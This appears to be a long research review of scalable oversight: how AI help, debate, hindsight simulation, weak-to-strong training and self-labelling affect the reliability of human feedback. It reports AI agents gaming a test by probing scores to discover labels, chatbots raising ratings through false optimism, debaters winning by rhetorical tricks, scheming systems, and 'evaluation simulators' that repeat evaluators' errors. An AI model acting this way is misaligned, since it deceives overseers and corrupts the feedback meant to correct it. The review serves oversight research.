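Help can give annotators a relevant fact, which moves their labels towards their informed preferences. It can also push them towards an answer through emphasis, wording or apparent authority. Since both change the label, a changed label alone does not show whether the help informed the annotator or biased them.

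When researchers know the right answer, they can give annotators the same kind of help in support of the right answer and the wrong one. Suppose this help moves annotators I percentage points towards the truth and S points towards whichever answer it supports. Help for the right answer then changes accuracy by I + S, and help for the wrong answer changes it by I − S. If accuracy rises by 15 points in the first case and falls by 5 in the second, I is 5 and S is 10, so most of the effect is persuasion.

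Preferences can't be checked against correct answers, but researchers can assign people a goal and test whether help changes how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. One clip can show more points so far while another shows better decisions that will earn more points later. People with identical values can therefore give opposite labels, depending on whether they think the question is about points so far or the quality of decisions. When the researchers displayed one of these quantities, or trained people to judge by it, the labels closely followed that rule. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings.

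This is useful to a developer whose reward model assumes one of the rules. It also shows how much the interface can affect labels even when annotators' values stay the same. For real preferences, a researcher could have two assistants with opposite leanings present the same facts to annotators, then ask the annotators again a week later with no assistant. Informed annotators should give similar answers with either assistant and still give them a week later.

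### Questions people can answer

The simplest approach is to avoid questions that annotators find hard. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) developed this idea for robots that learn from comparisons. An earlier method chose the questions expected to rule out the most hypotheses about a person's values, but it could ask the person to compare two options they considered equally good. The newer method also takes into account whether the person can answer confidently.

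Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses about what someone wants. On one question, the person would choose A 95% of the time under the first hypothesis and 5% of the time under the second. On another question, those probabilities are 55% and 45%. The robot predicts a 50% chance of A on both questions, but the answer to the first would provide about 0.71 bits of information about the person's values and the answer to the second about 0.007, because the second answer is mostly noise. The method therefore selects the first question.

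However, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that easy questions can't identify a person's preferences exactly, because that requires seeing choices close to the point where the person would switch. If someone would accept one false alarm to prevent an accident but not a thousand, their limit could be anywhere in between. Only harder questions, such as whether they would accept 20 or 50 false alarms, would narrow it down.

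The method also treats a question as hard only when the options are close in value. A question counts as easy if one option is a confident answer with a hidden error, because most annotators choose that answer without hesitation. Selecting easy questions is therefore much better at removing noise than at removing bias.

### Questions that reveal missing values

Sometimes people can judge something well but don't pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy to pay attention to it.

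In the robot's model, the probability of a demonstration depends on a sum of terms of the form

attention to a feature × its value to the person × how strongly the demonstration shows it.

If attention or value is zero, the term disappears, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person overlooked a feature or didn't care about it. The robot first looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues call this a causal intervention. Like the interventions described earlier, it can separate explanations that fit the original behaviour equally well.

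Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. They gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, or after the robot named the neglected feature. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

Most of this gain depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. Because it had told people which feature to focus on, it could treat the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were not significant. People did respond to the explanation, though: they mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and they let the other features vary more.

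In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which take less effort. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on neglected ones and asks people to focus on those when they compare two movements. In simulations with few questions, starting afresh beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with people, starting afresh and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more.

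The method interprets each answer as if the annotator had ignored every feature except the one asked about. Suppose the robot asks about distance from a person, and the movement that stays further away also passes over a hot stove. An annotator who cannot ignore the stove will choose the other movement, and the robot will infer that the annotator wants it to pass closer to the person.

Naming a feature may also suggest that it should matter. The 12 participants knew all four goals in advance, so the first study tested whether the robot could direct their attention, not whether it could change what they valued. A researcher could test for such a change by having the robot name a feature that people had said they did not care about, such as the apple. If they began to steer around it, the robot's question would have helped to create the preference.

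### Showing the consequences first

Annotators usually rate advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict how it will turn out. The AI's own words can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore distinguish two values:

foresight value = sum of (probability the annotator gives an outcome × value of the outcome),

hindsight value = sum of (probability a simulator gives an outcome × value of the outcome).

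The foresight value resembles the believed return in Lang and colleagues' model, except that here the annotator is mistaken about the future. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making people too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a user acts on the advice, a simulator predicts what happens next, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving a rating.

The simulator may take into account what the user bought, but it must not see the conversation in which the chatbot described it. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot then gains nothing by making false promises, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

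They tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a required feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. Otherwise it scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0. A language model played the evaluator during training, and 200 people then tried the resulting chatbots:

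| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 meets the withdrawal criterion, since people changed their verdict when they learned a relevant fact. Hindsight is therefore a good example of help that informs. However, the researchers told participants what to look for, so the study did not test preferences they already had. The chatbots were also small models from 2024.

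The simulator's errors can still do harm even when it is kept away from the conversation. Suppose it predicts a value of 0.9 for a television whose true value is 0.3, and correctly predicts 0.7 for another. The chatbot cannot inflate the first prediction, but it can steer customers towards the first television, and training will reward it for doing so. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

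### Deferring to an AI assistant

An AI assistant can help annotators by searching for evidence, criticising an answer or breaking a question into smaller ones. But annotators may simply adopt its verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead people to always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of involving them.

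Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found signs of this in a well-known 2022 experiment, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions was highest when people asked the model nothing further. Conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

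This strategy can look like oversight even when the person catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they could not already answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions, and a model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score 47.5% alone by guessing the rest. If they accept the model's answers to the rest instead, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, they score 99.3%, only 0.3 percentage points more than the model alone.

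Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants:

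1. gave a probability for each answer;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always;
3. revised their probabilities;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. Their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting all of them. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. When GPT-4 had got a question wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

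Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after their research, even for wrong answers, though by less. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Finding no contradiction can justify more confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should be 81% confident. But average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%, because confidence in the exposed ones drops to zero. A rise in average confidence on wrong answers therefore suggests that participants overestimated how likely their research was to reveal a mistake. This supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

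Annotators also differ in how readily they defer to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI more favourably left more of its wrong labels uncorrected. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens did not affect how people treated its labels on the next seven, so their prior attitudes may have mattered more than what they had just seen. However, more than half of the annotators did not answer the questions about attitudes.

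### Evidence without a verdict

The strongest positive result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which crowdworkers and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the crowdworkers' votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

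The researchers then tried different kinds of help on the same 280 sentences. These are the average accuracies of individual crowdworkers:

| What the assistant showed | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

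Showing only the evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. In the terms introduced earlier, I is about 5 and S about 3, so the help was mostly information. The full display helped more when the AI was right, but people made mistakes by following it when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict does not mean the evidence was misleading, so this division is only approximate.

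A majority vote of annotators who were shown evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the assisted votes were collected later, from a pool that included experienced workers. In a later round, unassisted crowdworkers and the AI together reached 90.3%. By then, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made results worse.

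These results are compatible with those of Recchia and colleagues. The crowdworkers benefited from a display that withheld the AI's verdict, on sentences where they were already more accurate than the AI. The freelancers had to judge specialist questions after seeing an answer from a model that had more specialist knowledge than they did. Developers will probably want help most often in the freelancers' situation.

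### Debate before human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. This should help the person judge correctly if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

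The single adviser was very persuasive. When a correct adviser disagreed with people who were wrong, 74.7% of them switched. When an incorrect adviser disagreed with people who were right, 50.7% gave up their correct answer. Half the difference between these rates gives I = 12, and their average gives S ≈ 63. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and the claims differed, but persuasion clearly outweighed information. Debate let each side answer the other. Among people with mainstream views, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for the single adviser.

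An adviser that is right half the time is a weak baseline, though, because ordinary chatbots choose which answer to defend and are usually right more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a more elaborate method had beaten human judges who simply consulted a leading model in this way. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which did not improve accuracy and did significantly worse than evidence alone.

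Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured persuasion directly. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: more jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or early repetition of a favourable point. Each trick was used by the side accusing the real culprit in some versions and by the side accusing an innocent suspect in others.

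Across 369 participants, the tricks moved choices by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. This figure is half the difference between a side's share of the votes when it used a trick and its share when its opponent did. Each trick on its own had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But an AI system trained to win debates might find better tricks.

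Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This could be an effect of order, but the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may just have been easier. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

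Dishonest debaters can also win without obvious rhetoric. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes earlier experiments in which people playing the debaters won with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

### Arguments that survive wrong human answers

In the theory of debate, a complicated claim rests on many smaller questions. The debaters lead the judge to one they disagree on, and the judge needs to answer only that question. Asking several people corrects for random mistakes, but if people are consistently wrong about the question, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

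One proposed debate protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones that people get wrong, and he supplies the answer himself whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds under any set of wrong answers within that limit.

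Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can mark two. If Alice's argument needs three particular answers, Bob can defeat it by changing one. If she has five separate lines of argument, each resting on a different question, and any three are enough, her case survives, but it fails at ε = 0.3%, when Bob can mark three. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, particularly those that depend on a few specialised facts, because Bob can use all his marks on those.

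A list of all Bob's marks would be impossibly long in practice, so the proposal instead uses a frozen copy of Bob, made at the start, to decide whether to mark each question as it comes up. The organisers can test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not mark too many. But the copy might have to work out much of the debate in advance.

The location of the errors matters as much as their number. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but that is 10,000 errors in a million questions, and a debater trained to win could steer every debate towards them. The error rate on the questions judges actually receive could then approach 100%. Developers could solve this problem by observing which questions trained debaters raise and measuring the error rate ε on those. But these questions may be strange, and there is little reason to expect people to answer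 99% of them correctly.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε where the truth is unknown. One reply is to have teams with more time and expertise answer a sample of the questions, and count how often they disagree with ordinary judges. If they agree on all 300 questions in a sample, the rate of disagreement is probably below 1%. This is useful, but it misses every error that the experts share with the judges. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how much error the system can guard against while remaining useful, which may be less than the amount people actually make.

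### When pieces of evidence share a flaw

Many questions cannot be settled by a chain of yes-or-no answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how people would judge whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They would have to combine many uncertain findings. In the paper's example, AI agents write ten papers that each give some evidence that the system is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

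Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each paper would certainly report a reassuring result for a safe system, and would do so half the time for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all the papers would be reassuring whatever the truth. A scheming system would then produce ten reassuring papers with probability

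0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. More papers based on the same theory could hardly reduce it further.

Each paper in this example can be correct about its own uncertainty while the combined verdict is badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say that findings can be linked because AI agents share training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods. Checking findings in pairs may not reveal these links. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

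This is a problem for methods that break a hard question into easier ones. Debate traditionally breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, which are easy to recombine. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method can properly recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Breaking a question up still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but no one has yet established that they do for this kind of research.

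One proposal is to have AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check carefully. Another AI system would test these studies by using them to predict the conclusions of the original research. Picking the most important existing papers would also reduce the number of links, but people would have to trust whoever picked them.

Giving annotators the same assistant can cause them to make the same mistakes. If annotators working alone are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote of 11 is wrong about 8% of the time. If they instead always follow a shared assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, each annotator becomes more accurate, but the majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more annotators no longer helps. A developer could limit this by giving annotators different assistants and collecting some labels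 without assistance.

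## Learning from answers people can check and applying it to those they cannot

Some answers will remain too hard for annotators to check, however much help they get. A developer can still train a model on accurate labels for the answers annotators can check, and hope that it applies the same standard to the rest. That depends on which rule the model learns, which accurate labels alone don't determine.

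### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a model learns from engineers' labels to mark programs as correct or faulty. At least two rules would fit the labels:

- The truth rule: mark a program as correct if it is correct. On questions of preference, the equivalent is to follow the annotator's informed preference.
- The approval rule: mark a program as correct if engineers would mark it as correct.

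| Program | Engineers' verdict | Truth rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and looks conventional | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Crashes at once | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Has a flaw too subtle for engineers to notice | Correct | Faulty | Correct |
| Works, but by a method engineers distrust | Faulty | Correct | Faulty |

The rules agree on every program that engineers judge correctly, so we could not tell from even a million labels on such programs which rule the model has learned. A reward model can fit the labels perfectly by predicting engineers' verdicts, but it will then reward hidden flaws, as described earlier.

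### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

Some labelling mistakes favour the approval rule. Suppose engineers label 1,000 programs and get 100 wrong. If the errors are random slips, the truth rule predicts 900 of the labels, and the approval rule does no better because nobody can predict a slip. A model could memorise the 100 wrong labels, but that wouldn't help it predict new ones. Now suppose the 100 errors are all faulty programs that the engineers approved because each had a comment claiming that someone had already checked it. The approval rule then predicts all 1,000 labels and the truth rule still predicts 900, so training favours the approval rule.

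Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the dangerous mistakes as "learnable" ones, where the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If engineers miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, the best guess about their verdict is still "faulty", and a model rewarded for matching them does best by telling the truth. If they miss it 70% of the time, the best guess is "correct", so the mistake is learnable. Friedl and colleagues prove that when training includes learnable mistakes, as opposed to random ones, every agent that earns the highest possible training reward is an "evaluation simulator", which answers as the evaluator would.

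The threshold of one half applies to a model that gives a single answer. A reward model that learns scores can also learn the 30%, and may give a flaw that engineers sometimes miss a higher score than one they always catch.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers study one version of the developer's hope, called easy-to-hard generalisation. They train a model on easy examples with reliable labels, then test it on hard examples whose answers they know but withhold from the model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing disagreement about the results. Some experiments found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, while others found that easy data added little.

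The evidence for training on hard examples can be thin. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), researchers trained copies of a small language model on examples of different difficulty and tested them on 15 competition mathematics problems. The copy trained on easy examples solved five problems (33.3%), the same as the untrained model, and the copy trained on the hardest examples solved six (40.0%).

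These experiments also measure how hard a problem is to solve rather than how hard its answer is to judge. A competition problem can be hard to solve but easy for a program to mark. Success on such problems shows that a skill carries over from easy cases, but it gives little indication of which rule a model would learn from human judgments, because the training labels contain no human mistakes to imitate. If hard examples do turn out to teach more, developers face a trade-off, because annotators' labels are least reliable on answers that are hard to judge.

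### Strong models with weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong training comes closer to the problem of imperfect annotators. A weaker model plays the part of the annotators and labels the data, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. Researchers introduced this set-up in 2023. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and the student recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. The usual measure of success is

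performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

A student model can outperform the supervisor it learns to imitate. Theorists have proposed three explanations: the student may be able to represent patterns that the supervisor can't, penalties on complicated solutions may stop it from copying every error, or training may end before it has learned all the errors. The last two suggest that the student's advantage would shrink if the supervisor's errors were simple enough to learn early.

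*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported much stronger results. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, were set to invent better training methods. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, with a very small model supervising one about eight times larger. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

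One of the agents' methods resembles the reliability weighting described earlier. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such pairs, picks B. The odds for A fall from 4 to 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7, so A still has a 73% chance of being better.

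The 0.97 figure probably overstates what the methods would achieve elsewhere. The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and some exploited this by keeping whichever random starting point scored best, or by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to discover the correct label. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried the reliability-weighting method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, in Anthropic's production training of a much larger model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

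Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead discard labels that the supervisor probably got wrong. They train a small network on questions with known answers to predict whether the supervisor's answer is right, based on the supervisor's internal activations. They then apply this network to a different dataset and train the student only on the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. In tests of general knowledge, these students' performance did not differ significantly from that of students trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, and was better in one and worse in two.

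The choice of measure matters a good deal here. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student, not from the supervisor. In one of their settings, the supervisor was right 43.1% of the time:

| How the student was trained | Accuracy | Gap recovered from supervisor | Gap recovered from untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
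| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

A method that taught the student almost nothing would look successful on the usual measure, because the student already knew far more than its supervisor.

The method also has no direct equivalent for people, because developers can read a small model's activations but not an annotator's. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that relying on outward signs such as stated confidence often leads to high trust in confident errors. Even between models, the trust network became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

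### Refining the examples instead of the model

Weak supervisors can supply demonstrations and comparisons as well as simple verdicts. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens to the standard training sequence when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small language model in the supervisor's role wrote example answers to school mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions, and a second version of it chose the better of two answers. Larger models then learned from these examples and choices.

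The larger models trained on the flawed examples outperformed their supervisors on every task, though they copied some errors and did much worse than models trained on correct examples. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, added little or made performance worse when it used the unreliable comparisons, but it improved the same starting model when it used correct ones.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a small penalty, the model learned to exploit mistakes in the comparisons. A large penalty prevented this but also kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples.

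Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the examples. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat answers from its own training data.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
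4. Replace existing answers where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset in most experiments, starting with the choices made most confidently.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

On mathematics problems, with a model of 2 billion parameters supervising one of 7 billion, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
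|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| The same, with two adjustments for random label errors: cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The adjusted versions assume that labels flip at random. Ye and colleagues think these versions helped little because errors on complex tasks tend to be systematic, arising from social biases or failures of reasoning. Refinement also outperformed preference optimisation on the other tasks. But it needed the supervisor, since performance fell when the researchers replaced old answers with new ones without any comparison.

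They suggest that the examples will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on how the new answers compare with the old ones. Suppose the old answer is wrong and the new one right in 150 cases, and the reverse in 100. A supervisor who picks the right answer 60% of the time corrects 90 examples and spoils 40, for a net gain of 50. The break-even point is 40%. But if the wrong answers sound more confident and the supervisor picks the right one only 30% of the time, refinement corrects 45 examples and spoils 70. The method therefore tolerates a lot of noise, but a strong enough shared bias still makes the examples worse.

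Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with people. Online workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped wood, and another replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine learning method of that name. Over two rounds, refinement steadily improved a 70-billion-parameter model, while preference optimisation either improved it slowly or levelled off.

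This result is encouraging, but the workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, since the pattern resembled the simulations in which examples were poor and comparisons were correct. Even people in a hurry can recognise a better explanation of a random forest, but they may be unable to recognise a better proof however much time they have. In the second round, workers also chose fewer of the models' answers. The experiments did not include RLHF with a separate reward model.

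### Labels from a model's own consistency

It is possible to leave out the weak supervisor altogether. A language model has already read a great deal of human judgement about truth and helpfulness, so a developer might draw labels from the model itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for the set of labels with the highest value of

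α × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model would predict each of four labels with 90% probability from the other three, the sum is about −0.42. If it would predict each with only 60% probability, the sum is −2.04. The highest scores therefore go to labels that seem to express a single idea. The penalty for contradictions prevents a trivial solution in which every label is "true", because two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right.

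The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor start. Models trained on the resulting labels reached these accuracies:

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on other labels |
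|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

On the last task, each human training label came from one annotator, while the test used the majority vote of four. Training on the model's own labels may have worked better because they contained less noise from individual annotators. In a larger trial, an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 whose reward model was trained without human labels matched one whose reward model was trained with them. Another reward model scored the first assistant higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

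The model's own mistakes also did less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's own labels, and the randomly flipped labels led to worse results. Predictable errors can still be dangerous, because a supervisor with a predictable bias can teach a student a mistake it would not otherwise make. Here, though, the model's own labels contained mistakes it was already inclined to make.

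Consistency alone cannot identify the truth, because swapping every "true" with "false" can leave a set of labels just as consistent. This is another form of the minus-sign problem. The model resolves it because it has learned what the words mean, so human judgement still enters through the text it has read. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes the whole process as semi-supervised, and proves that it succeeds when the original model already approximates the true data-generating process well.

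That condition seriously limits the method's ability to recover a particular person's values. Wen and colleagues tested it on a preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because the model's general concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentioning the sun. The method can recover what people commonly want, or at least what the model has learned they want, but information about an unusual preference has to come from the person who holds it.

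### When another feature stands out more than the truth

Labels can also be consistent because they all track the wrong thing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods based on consistency and methods that learn from easy examples. Several used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The paper didn't test the search method just described, but it included a substitute that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

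Researchers gave models pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong, and stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This statement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of public statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

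The methods were also overconfident where no correct answer existed. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, and hoped for confident scores on the mathematics and middling scores on the political claims. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence in both, no method reached 60%. A developer who trained a reward model on such labels could end up with one that scores contested values as if they were facts.

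The third test, on rare cases, required methods to score safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Most methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one no more than 75% of the time. The exception was a probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It ranked the pair correctly 87% of the time when it used the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that training on easy examples can generalize surprisingly far, but not reliably.

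Combining several probes, or combining consistency with easy examples, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use. The researchers could measure the failures only because they knew the right answers, but developers would use these methods on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

In a 2021 report, Christiano and two colleagues gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the general task of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things people can't observe. Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about this task. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on a mistaken linesman. But they also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable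 agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

The theorem has four premises:

- The training reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, so it may produce any of them.

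Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would give. In training, the evaluator is always right, so this agent's answers are all true and earn full reward. It behaves there just as an honest agent would, so an indifferent strategy does not rule it out. But when the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the wrong answer even if it knows the right one.

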